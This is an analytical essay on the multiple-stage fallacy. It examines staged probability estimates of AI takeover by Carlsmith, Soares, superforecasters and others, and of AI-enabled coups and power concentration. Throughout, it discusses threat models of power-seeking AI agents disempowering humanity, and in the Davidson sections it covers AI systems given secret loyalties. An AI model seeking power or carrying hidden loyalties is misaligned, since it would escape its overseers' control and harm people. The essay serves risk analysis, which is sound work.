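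A dice game was described without the words "probability" and "and". Players chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence can appear only if the shorter one does. Of the 125 people who played for real money, 65% picked the longer one, probably because a sequence with more green looks more typical of that die.

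Wording and training affect how often people commit the conjunction fallacy, though misunderstanding does not fully explain it. Only 56% of students committed it when they chose which statement about Linda to bet $10 on. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the combination as more likely when they saw both statements.

Other researchers suspect that people average the probabilities when they should multiply them. The average of 80% and 20% is 50%, but two independent events with those probabilities both happen only 16% of the time. Nilsson and colleagues found that a weighted average predicted most of their participants' estimates better than multiplication did. When participants had memory aids showing the separate probabilities, their estimates improved and multiplication described them better than before. If this explanation is right, writing the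 stages down and using a calculator should remove most of the error.

Averaging can't explain everything either, because an average lies between the numbers that go into it. Tversky and Kahneman told 96 students about a runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4:06. Nearly half (48%) thought he was more likely to run the second half in under 1:55 and finish in under four minutes than to achieve either time considered separately. Averaging also doesn't explain why errors halved with the unrelated Mr G. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that averaging might cause some mistakes, particularly when people have numerical probabilities in front of them, as a reader does when guessing the overall probability from a list of stages without multiplying.

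A third family of explanations attributes the fallacy to random noise. In a 2014 model by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, people estimate a probability by recalling examples, and misread each one with some small probability *d*. On average, an event with a true probability *P* then gets an estimate of

(1 − 2d) × P + d.

If *d* is 10%, people will estimate 82% for something that is 90% likely and 18% for something that is 10% likely. When a combination of events is almost as likely as one of those events alone, people will sometimes give the combination the higher estimate by accident.

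Tversky and Kahneman had already rejected this sort of account in 1983, doubting that people have a consistent set of beliefs behind their errors. Also, if equal amounts of random error affect judgements of a combination and its part, people should rate the combination as more likely at most half the time, far less often than they did for Linda. Costello and Watts allow for more random error in judgements of combinations, which can raise that rate.

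Noise may still be important for staged estimates, because it pulls probabilities towards the middle whether or not it causes the conjunction fallacy. With *d* at 10%, four independent stages that each have a 90% chance would appear to have a joint probability of 45% instead of 66%. Four stages at 10% would appear to have a joint probability of 0.1%, ten times the correct 0.01%. So middling probabilities make the product too low when the stages are likely, as Yudkowsky argued, and too high when they are unlikely. There is some independent evidence that reported beliefs bunch together. In seven versions of their experiment, Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that these beliefs were more concentrated than the truth the experimenters had set up. They suggest that forecasts may vary less than the events do.

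### From the laboratory to political forecasts

Most of these participants were students or paid volunteers who spent a few minutes on each problem and had no special knowledge of it. A person estimating the chance of an AI power grab can take weeks, use a spreadsheet and ask colleagues to look for mistakes. That should reduce errors from averaging and simple arithmetic. It is less likely to reduce errors from representativeness, since the physicians and the forecasters in Istanbul made them even when judging events in their own fields.

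Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had designed their problems to produce the conjunction fallacy, and that the results did not show how common it is elsewhere. They thought the tests in which each person saw only one version were more realistic, because people in ordinary life don't compare a scenario with a shorter version of it. By that standard, the Istanbul experiment is the most relevant evidence about direct estimates of political events, and it suggests that these estimates will be too high when the question describes how the event comes about. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unconnected ones. She concluded that people use different strategies to judge combinations, so a single correction may not work for all of them.

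The Clinton experiment is the closest match for conditional probabilities. But the election was already over, the students considered only two states at a time, and the same kind of event had happened 50 times that night, once in each state. A forecaster thinking about stage D of a power grab has to imagine three successes in a row, in a world with technology that does not exist yet. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their supposers may have been unable to imagine what it would be like to believe the result. If so, people should find it even harder to imagine a world so unlike their own.

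## What happened when the risk of AI takeover was estimated in stages?

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy when he made the best-known staged estimate of the risk of AI takeover. He cited Yudkowsky's post, listed ways his estimate might mislead, and tried to correct for them. Some critics still thought his estimate was far too low. Expert forecasters who used the same stages gave even lower estimates.

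### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Loosely, he meant an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His argument is about AI agents that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. He gave these probabilities, each after the first conditional on the ones above it:

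- It becomes possible and affordable to build such agents (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
- It is much harder to build agents that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed agents seek power in ways that do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
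- That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%.

His comments on the figures show that he was trying to condition each one on the earlier stages. He wrote that the chance of great harm "goes up a lot" if dangerous agents are tempting to deploy. He went no higher than 65% because he expected smaller accidents to come first and provoke a response, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He thought the outlook would be dire after a disaster on that scale. But a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he did not think total disempowerment would necessarily follow.

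He couldn't tell whether he had adjusted far enough. He accepted that Yudkowsky's main criticisms (updating too little, avoiding high probabilities and omitting routes to the outcome) might apply to his own figures. For example, he had omitted the possibility that somebody might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such routes might add a percentage point or two.

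As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, almost the same answer as before. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of six premises. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. He also pointed out that a short list can hide necessary steps, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better.

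His uncertainty was much larger than any of these corrections. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

People's direct impressions of the whole scenario also conflicted. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. To this commenter, the world looked like one in which it would happen. Carlsmith felt instead that the scenario was "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. A direct estimate would have depended heavily on which of these impressions the estimator started with.

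### Soares's review

Soares reviewed the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. He assigned the three premises of the shorter version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's figure.

Soares thought the method was partly to blame. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around one half, so they will get about 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the multiple-stage fallacy.

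Carlsmith's numbers don't fit this account very well. The geometric mean of the probabilities he gave is 61% for his six premises and 36% for his three. If he had used 61% for each of the three, his overall estimate would have been 23%. He evidently lowered his figures when he merged the premises, as he should have, but this is less impressive than it looks because he was trying to be consistent.

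Soares's own answers provided better evidence. He quickly guessed a probability for each of the six original premises, and these multiplied to 69%, compared with 77% when he used three premises. He took the drop as a sign that he had failed to update fully, and said his real estimate was above 77% anyway. The drop was fairly small because he was willing to assign probabilities like 95% and 100%.

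Carlsmith replied that arguments differ in how many separate conditions they contain. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you has several unlikely parts, and their probabilities should be multiplied. In other cases, all the stages depend mainly on one underlying fact, and a good argument makes that fact a premise. If Trump's nomination in 2016 depended mainly on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should have estimated how likely that was, then added the chance that he would win without being one.

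He suggested a few facts that might link the premises about AI takeover: very rapid progress in AI, a generally incompetent civilisation, or Yudkowsky being right about things in general. But he saw no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond. These would be linked mainly in a forecaster's beliefs, because learning that Yudkowsky was right about one would be a reason to trust him on the others.

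This led Carlsmith to propose a different pair of premises, that AGI arrives by 2070 and that, if it does, Yudkowsky's institute is right about the danger. Someone who assigned these probabilities of 65% and 20%, and took "right" to mean that catastrophe was nearly certain, would estimate the risk at about 13% before adding any risk from cases where the institute was wrong.

Carlsmith had also restated his premises as reasons to expect safety, in case readers thought it more virtuous to give any claim a low probability. Soares replied that this left the calculation the same, and that a fair comparison would list several things survival requires. His example was 20 years to prepare (50%), an easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, though he stressed that these weren't his own numbers. Carlsmith found the example helpful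 but thought the result depended mostly on whether survival requires all three.

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed mainly about AI and governments. Soares thought AI systems would rarely do a trillion dollars of damage without going on to kill everyone, and that governments would waste any warning they got. COVID had cost perhaps $10 trillion, yet he expected it would not end gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He could readily imagine research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres if a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it. Soares agreed that so many deaths might prompt such a response, but thought it very unlikely that an AI system would be capable of that much damage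 and no more.

Correcting for dependence between the stages could not have closed the whole gap. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that anyone could build powerful agents by 2070, so his product could not have exceeded 65% even if he had given every later stage a probability of 100%.

He did move towards Soares's view in May 2022, though, when he added a note putting his overall estimate above 10%, without new figures for the premises. His original figures for the last four premises multiply to 9.9%, so even certainty about the first two would not have taken him past 10%. He must have raised at least one later figure or given more weight to other routes. In his replies to Soares, he had said he was thinking of revising the chance of disempowerment because it seemed more closely tied to trillion-dollar damage than he had allowed. Raising that figure from 40% to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%.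 If that was his reason, he had made the mistake Yudkowsky describes, despite having warned his readers about it.

### Twelve reviewers

Soares was one of twelve people who gave probabilities in reviews of the report. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares).

Nine of the reviewers answered for all six premises. For eight of the nine, the overall estimate is within one percentage point of the product of their answers. For example, Ben Garfinkel's answers multiply to 0.4% and Neel Nanda's to 9%, and those are the overall estimates they gave. The reviewers probably calculated their overall estimates by multiplying, which would guarantee a match. The match would be good evidence for the method if they had made the overall estimates separately.

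The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress. His answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued for giving some weight to the views of pessimists. He put the chance that powerful agents would be feasible by 2070 at 77%. To reach 65% through these premises alone, his other five figures would have to multiply to 84%, but they multiply to 57%. The gap between 44% and 65% might come from conditional probabilities that he thought he had set too low, from routes to takeover outside the list, or from deference to other people. His answers don't show which of the two estimates was better.

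Of the 54 probabilities that the nine reviewers gave, 49 were between 10% and 95%. Yudkowsky would expect this of people who avoid extreme probabilities, but truly uncertain people would answer the same way. Not every reviewer avoided extremes, since Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that alignment would be much harder in the relevant sense and a 0.5% chance of disempowerment. These two figures are the main reason his overall estimate was so low.

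Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability also tended to give high probabilities to others. This correlation shows that some reviewers were more pessimistic than others, not that the events themselves are dependent. Two reviewers could both think that two stages are independent, with one giving each stage 80% and the other giving each 20%. Their answers would be perfectly correlated, although neither sees any connection between the stages. Events can also be dependent when reviewers' answers show no correlation. If every reviewer gave event A a 50% chance and was certain that event B would follow if A happened, their answers would not vary and so could not be correlated, even though B depends heavily on A. To learn about dependence between the events, we would have to ask each reviewer how much one event changes the probability of another.

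The correlation does matter when we combine the reviewers' views. The average of the nine products is 11.2%. If we average the nine answers to each premise and then multiply the averages, we get 5.6%, so combining the views one stage at a time has again lowered the result.

### The superforecasters

In 2022 and 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one of them first reviewed the report on their own. They then challenged one another's answers on a shared platform, where another 12 joined in, and updated their forecasts for the last time in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published their median answers:

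| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares's quick guess | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful agents are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Nearly all humans disempowered | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
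| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | above 77% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which together have a 42% chance on their figures and 21% on his. Almost all their optimism comes from the last three, so their low answer is not the result of mild doubt spread over many stages. A critic who suspects that they updated too little should look first at their 5%, because it is meant for a world where AI agents have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. Their 40% is for whether losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. As Carlsmith pointed out, that is largely a question of ethics, and forecasting skill may not help much. If his 95% replaced their 40%, their product would be 0.5%.

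Their overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This could mean that working in stages lowered their numbers, but there are other explanations. One is that the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probability of two stages. The first gives 10% and 10%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 90% and 20%. The median for each stage is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. But multiplying each forecaster's own estimates gives 1%, 18% and 18%, with a median of 18%.

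Multiplying the median answers can also give a higher figure than taking the median of the reviewers' individual products. For the nine reviewers who answered all of Carlsmith's questions, the first method gives 9.6% and the second gives 3.5%. Rounding may matter too, since someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may write 1% without meaning to distinguish it from 0.2%.

In answer to separate questions, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. If it did arrive by then, they thought there was a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. That 6% can't be compared directly with their staged estimate of 1% to measure the effect of the stages, because it assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying it by the 40% chance of that gives 2.4%. The separate question also covers another 130 years and includes catastrophes that don't satisfy all of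 Carlsmith's premises. The definitions differ too. The superforecasters gave "AGI" a 40% chance and Carlsmith's "powerful agents" an 80% chance, and Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions justified such a large gap.

A better test would compare two estimates of the same event by the same person. Good Judgment asked for this comparison in its survey. After explaining the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy, it asked each superforecaster whether the product of their answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's post gives the wording of the question but doesn't report how many superforecasters gave each answer, and that can't be worked out from the medians.

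Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' lower estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust them on long-term questions, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view, reasoning that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower numbers had to make him less confident. He gave no new figure, so the latest estimate attached to his report is still "above 10%". He has since joined the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

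### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

The estimate by Bentham's Bulldog, whose real name is Matthew Adelstein, has a different structure. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI and estimated the chance that each would do so if the ones before it had failed:

| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
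| Roughly current training methods make them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| A frightening near-miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He considered 2.6% an alarming risk that called for much more work on AI safety. He defended the calculation on the grounds that he had made every figure conditional.

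Harms replied that some of the reasons given for the later figures didn't take into account the condition that earlier stages had failed. The argument for expecting better alignment methods, for example, includes using reinforcement learning (training an AI system with rewards) to shape its motives, and training it in many different environments. But that stage matters only if current training has failed, and current training relies on much the same techniques. Harms thought Bentham's Bulldog was counting the same evidence for safety twice. He suggested merging the two stages into one, with a 91% chance of success if the original figures were right.

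Harms found a similar problem in the last stage. Bentham's Bulldog had argued that an AI system might not be able to develop the weapons it needed without running experiments that people would notice. But this stage assumes that no warning has led people to shut AI down, so Harms asked why it would matter if the system had to experiment in the open. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that people who had missed or ignored earlier signs might still react to an obvious weapons programme, but he would need to argue for this separately, because the assumption makes such a reaction less likely.

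Bentham's Bulldog gave a 60% chance that a near-miss would save humanity, and Harms used his opponent's own method to challenge that estimate. For a near-miss to save humanity, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, defeat it, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. But these steps are positively dependent too, since people who had noticed the danger and united against it would probably be more willing than usual to accept a ban.

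The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much these objections could matter. If the chance of finding better methods falls from 70% to 40%, the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 33%, and the chance that AI can't win from 20% to 5%, the risk rises from 2.6% to about 10%. Also cutting the chance that current training is enough from 70% to 10% raises the risk to 31%, but that change has nothing to do with the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms and Bentham's Bulldog disagree about whether today's AI models are already aligned, and Harms called their dispute over training the least tractable one between them.

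Bentham's Bulldog had written "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people's ratings steer an AI system's training. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, said that Bentham's Bulldog was using the term as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that he might have misread the term, and that much of his section on training might then fail. But the commenter's reading strengthens the charge of double counting, because if every current method has failed, only new ones can help at the next stage.

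Harms also complained that the estimate omitted some routes to disaster. Bentham's Bulldog treated deliberate misuse separately, but his five stages barely account for a gradual loss of human power through economic competition, or for dangers nobody has thought of.

Another difficulty is how much weight to give other people's estimates. Bentham's Bulldog noted that several people he respects give much higher figures, including the philosopher Toby Ord (10%), the researcher Carl Shulman (20%) and the blogger Scott Alexander (one in three). Giving Alexander's figure a 10% weight and his own the rest would more than double his estimate, to 5.7%. He was wary of deferring to others because he thought it would have misled him about other supposed threats to humanity. He also argued that an outsider would see considerable uncertainty at many of the steps and would still reach a figure near his.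 Harms warned against this kind of estimating by feel with his example of the next hundred years.

Harms would replace the five stages with two, in which people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if people build it, and Harms considers anyone who puts that chance below 5% overconfident or uninformed. Using two stages leaves less room to count evidence twice or update too little, but it also hides the reasoning. Harms could point out specific mistakes only because Bentham's Bulldog had written out five stages and defended each one.

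Bentham's Bulldog defended the estimate on the Doom Debates podcast *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). The host had already accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy, but admitted in a comment on Harms's reply that he hadn't been able to pin down what was wrong with the stages the way Harms had.

### Transformative AGI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a longer list of stages in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They defined transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all human work cheaply. They estimated when it would arrive, which is only one part of the risk of a takeover.

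"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" first lists five requirements: better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs, better robots, and a huge increase in the supply of chips and power. It gives each a probability between 16% and 60%, which multiply to about 1%. It then multiplies this by a 38% chance of avoiding five kinds of disruption, including wars, regulation, pandemics and economic depressions, for an overall estimate of about 0.4%.

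A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a central example of the multiple-stage fallacy and looked for specific mistakes. Much of the argument about war concerned Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But the figure for war was meant for a world on course for a massive increase in chip production, where Taiwan would probably matter less. One of the two authors called this "a great criticism" and agreed that they might have relied too much on where factories are today. The critic also suspected that most of the five requirements were aspects of a single trend in AI, so that progress on one would make the others more likely.

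The list also included five events that could delay AI and none that could speed it up. The critic suggested three: an international race, a scientific breakthrough made by early and expensive AI, or an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world on course for 2043, the estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. These figures may be too high because, as the critic acknowledged, a world decades behind schedule would need an enormous boost. But the original estimate was so low that even a small chance of acceleration could multiply it several times. The author who replied agreed that it was "very reasonable" to include such cases.

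### Stages that have since come true

By December 2026, AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves, and AI had made major breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. Carlsmith listed scientific research as one source of power. On a plain reading, his first premise has come true decades before his deadline, and the competition to build and sell AI agents supports his second. A stricter reader might doubt that success in these fields brings enough power, or that the agents understand power well enough to satisfy the first premise.

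If both premises have come true, Carlsmith's original figures imply a 9.9% chance of catastrophe by 2070, up from 5.1%. The superforecasters' medians imply 0.3%, and Soares's quick guesses imply 81%. Getting past these stages has therefore done little to settle the disagreement, which was mostly about the later stages.

Learning that the first premise is true could still help us decide whose judgment to trust. Suppose the nine reviewers who gave six answers represent rival views that start out equally credible. Averaged equally, their figures for the five later premises give a 16% risk. Giving more credit to reviewers who thought the first premise was likelier raises the risk to 18%. The increase is small because the reviewers differed much less about whether powerful agents would be feasible by 2070 than about the dangers that would follow. But because their probabilities were for 2070,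 this calculation understates how much the early arrival of such agents favours people with shorter timelines, such as Kokotajlo, whose median date was 2030.

Less of the other lists has come true. Nobody has yet built the superintelligent agents in Bentham's Bulldog's first stage. In January 2026 he raised the chance that such agents could defeat humanity from 70% to 80%, which lifts the product of his estimates from 2.3% to 2.6%. He did so after learning that a personal computer could probably run an AI model, not because an earlier stage had come true. On Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list, algorithms have improved greatly, but AI cannot yet do nearly all human work cheaply. In their remark about Taiwan, they conceded a point about a conditional probability, and they too did so before any of their requirements had clearly been met.

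Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in 2022, also before these developments. If he still gave the first two premises a 52% chance of both being true, his new estimate implies a risk of more than 19% once both are true. If he was already nearly certain of them, it implies a risk of only a little over 10%.

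## How do these criticisms apply to estimates of AI power grabs?

Few people have published a probability for an AI power grab. Most available estimates are one person's guess in an interview or blog post, and they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. None of the estimates below has had the premise-by-premise review that Carlsmith's estimate of AI takeover received.

### Davidson's 10%

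In August 2025, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, without giving a time frame. Speaking on episode *46* of the podcast AXRP, he called the number "very made up" and said he would give roughly the same figure for AI takeover. In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he again guessed 10% for the United States, this time over the next 30 years. He would have said around 2% based on existing political trends alone, ignoring AI.

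When Filan asked him to explain the 10%, Davidson began with claims he considered fairly likely. He said that a very small number of companies would develop superintelligent AI. The government could take control of these systems if it tried, but if it didn't, the power would stay with companies whose chief executives face few effective checks. Those executives would probably use AI to increase their own influence, at least a little.

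He thought two further steps were less likely. Somebody would have to do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, before the world had put checks in place. The plan would then have to work. He suggested 40% for each, which he said led to a figure of roughly 10%.

Two steps at 40% each have a combined probability of 16%. For the total to be 10%, the likelier steps need a combined probability of about 63%, as four steps at 89% each would have. The numbers are consistent, but we learn little from this because Davidson named the total first and supplied the steps afterwards. The total is also sensitive to the probabilities of the steps. He said only that the two harder steps were no more than 50% likely. If each were 30% likely, the total would be 5.6%, and if each were 50% likely, it would be 15.6%.

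Whether 16% is the right product depends on what the second 40% means. If it is the chance that a plan would work, whether or not anyone tries it, then 16% is probably too low, because people are more likely to try a plan when they can see that it would work. Suppose a plan would work in 40% of possible situations, and potential plotters go ahead 70% of the time when it would and 20% of the time when it wouldn't. They go ahead 40% of the time overall, as Davidson supposed, but a successful attempt happens 28% of the time instead of 16%. Multiplying by the probabilities of the other, more likely steps then gives 17.5% instead of 10%.

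Davidson probably meant his 40% as a conditional probability. He described the last step as asking whether the plan would "actually work out", so he seems to have been picturing an attempt already under way. Raising the figure for dependence would then count the dependence twice. He might still have updated too little on the imagined attempt, like the students who only supposed that Clinton had won a state, but we can't tell from a figure he made up during a conversation.

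### Adding the company and executive routes

As he talked, Davidson began to think that 10% might be too low. Either a company's leaders or a head of state could seize power, and he wondered whether he should add the probabilities of the two routes. The steps he had just described, which involved secret loyalties and company executives, mostly belong to the company route.

If each route has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how much they overlap:

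| How the two routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Both would succeed in exactly the same circumstances | 10% |
| If one would succeed, the other has a 30% chance | 17% |
| Independent | 19% |
| Never both | 20% |

The routes share several causes. Rapid AI progress, weak oversight and an automated military would help either a president or a chief executive seize power, which is a reason to expect a total below 19%.

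Before adding the 10% for each route, a forecaster also has to check that each figure includes the chance of getting onto that route. In Davidson's account, the government either takes control of the most powerful AI or leaves it with the companies. Suppose it takes control in 40% of cases, and a coup follows 10% of the time whoever is in control. The executive route then contributes 4% and the company route 6%, for a total of 10%. Adding 10% and 10% would overstate the risk, because each figure applies only to its own branch.

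There is also no particular reason to give both routes the same figure. A company has to hide what it is doing. Davidson pointed out that someone might invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of an old model and expose the secret loyalty. He also expects a future military to rely on hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than copies of one model, and its contractors might notice flaws in their designs. A president can act openly and claim legal authority for each step, but has an earlier difficulty in getting exclusive access to the AI systems. A company has that access to its own systems by default, whereas the executive branch would have to intervene substantially to get it.

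### From a coup to AI power concentration

Davidson's 10% is for a coup in one country, the United States. An estimate of AI power concentration needs a further stage, E, in which the new rulers gain unchecked power over everyone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that an account of any route to permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting the situation fail. If E followed 40% of American coups, the estimate would fall from 10% to 4%.

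The probability of E depends heavily on the country. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very high risk of an executive coup, because their leaders have already completed at least half the steps. But a ruler of a less powerful country could carry out such a coup and remain far from controlling the world. This is less true of the United States. Davidson expects a democratic America to share some of the benefits of AI, partly because many of its political coalitions value trade and foreign allies, and partly because its companies compete to sell AI abroad. A dictator could instead force those companies to charge extortionate prices, and foreign buyers might have nowhere else to go.

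The stages could also happen in a different order. 80,000 Hours suggests that a power grab could be the final step if power had already become very concentrated by other means. Most of E would then happen before D, and a forecaster who imagined an ordinary government being overthrown would be estimating the probability of the wrong event.

80,000 Hours is most worried about power grabs, economic forces and the erosion of people's ability to understand events occurring together. Whoever seizes a government or a leading company can more easily amass wealth and control information. Wealth buys political influence, and a confused public is less able to resist power grabs or the concentration of wealth. The effect of this dependence on the total risk varies with how many of the three are needed to concentrate power. Suppose each has a 20% chance. If any one is enough, the total risk is 49% if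 they are independent but only 20% if they always occur together. If at least two are needed, perfect dependence instead raises the risk from 10% to 20%.

These mechanisms can operate without a coup. Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote Forethought's report, pointed to more gradual dynamics in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that needs no coordinated attempt to seize power. Companies replace workers with AI and grow richer, then use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement. People might try to protect their economic position through the state, but the same companies are influencing the state. The stages of this process are therefore positively dependent. The paper is about humanity as a whole losing influence, though, which need not leave a small group in charge.

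Some developments would instead make both a power grab and an economic monopoly less likely. 80,000 Hours mentions that AI progress might come to depend less on expensive training, which would let more companies reach the frontier, or that an intelligence explosion (rapid progress caused by AI improving AI) might stall and let other companies catch up. An estimate that combined the probabilities of a power grab and a monopoly as if they were independent would leave out these shared influences.

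### Other published numbers

The newest estimate covers AI power concentration itself. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Nonplus describes the ranges as wide and the method as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

This 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both happen should halve this to 11.5%, then add the chance that power becomes concentrated in some other way, such as through AI that falls short of superintelligence.

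More than half of the risk that nonplus describes comes from routes that involve a head of government. The most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and stop it. An alliance with that government would remove this obstacle, so an estimator who considers companies and presidents separately could miss one of the most likely routes.

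Adding the probabilities of the different routes is correct for this outcome because only one group of fewer than 25 people can end up controlling the future, even though two groups might both be in a position to stage a coup.

Bentham's Bulldog gives an 8% chance of catastrophe from people misusing AI, as Harms notes, separate from the 2.6% that his five stages produced for misaligned AI. Quoting the 2.6% as his total for AI would leave out most of the risk he sees. If the two kinds of catastrophe exclude each other, his total is 10.6%.

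Misuse could include things other than power grabs, such as an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon, so we can only make a rough comparison. On his figures, people build superintelligent agents and align them in about 82% of cases. If all the misuse happens in those cases, its probability given aligned superintelligence is about 10%. This is less than half the 23% that nonplus gives on a similar assumption, although he might not regard every extreme concentration of power as a catastrophe.

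Other forecasts concern events that might come before a power grab. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. The average estimate was 34%, assuming that somebody in the United States built the first such system by 2035.

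The participants were very uncertain, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. Experts' estimates averaged 40% and forecasters' averaged 28%, and discussion barely changed them. Participants also saw what share of 35 past innovations the government had led. This ranged from 23% for earlier advances in AI to 78% for megaprojects, so their estimates depended heavily on which comparison they found most relevant.

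The workshop divided the 34% among five forms the project could take. The most likely were a consortium of laboratories (14%) and a single private contractor (9%), followed by a government laboratory (4%), a nationalised company (4%) and legal compulsion (3%). Only one form can apply to the first system, so these figures add up to 34%. Participants then gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control such a project. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives 15.6%. This result is still conditional on an American system by 2035, and it is the chance of a situation in which a power grab might be easier, not the chance of a power grab.

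*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked members of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert and superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same. In a scenario of rapid progress, where by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would turn authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

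Someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance should multiply the 25% by that, which gives five percentage points, and then add whatever the slower scenarios contribute. The panel's outcome also differs from a power grab. Countries that become authoritarian through ordinary democratic backsliding, with little help from AI, can count towards it, but a successful coup in the United States alone would not be enough.

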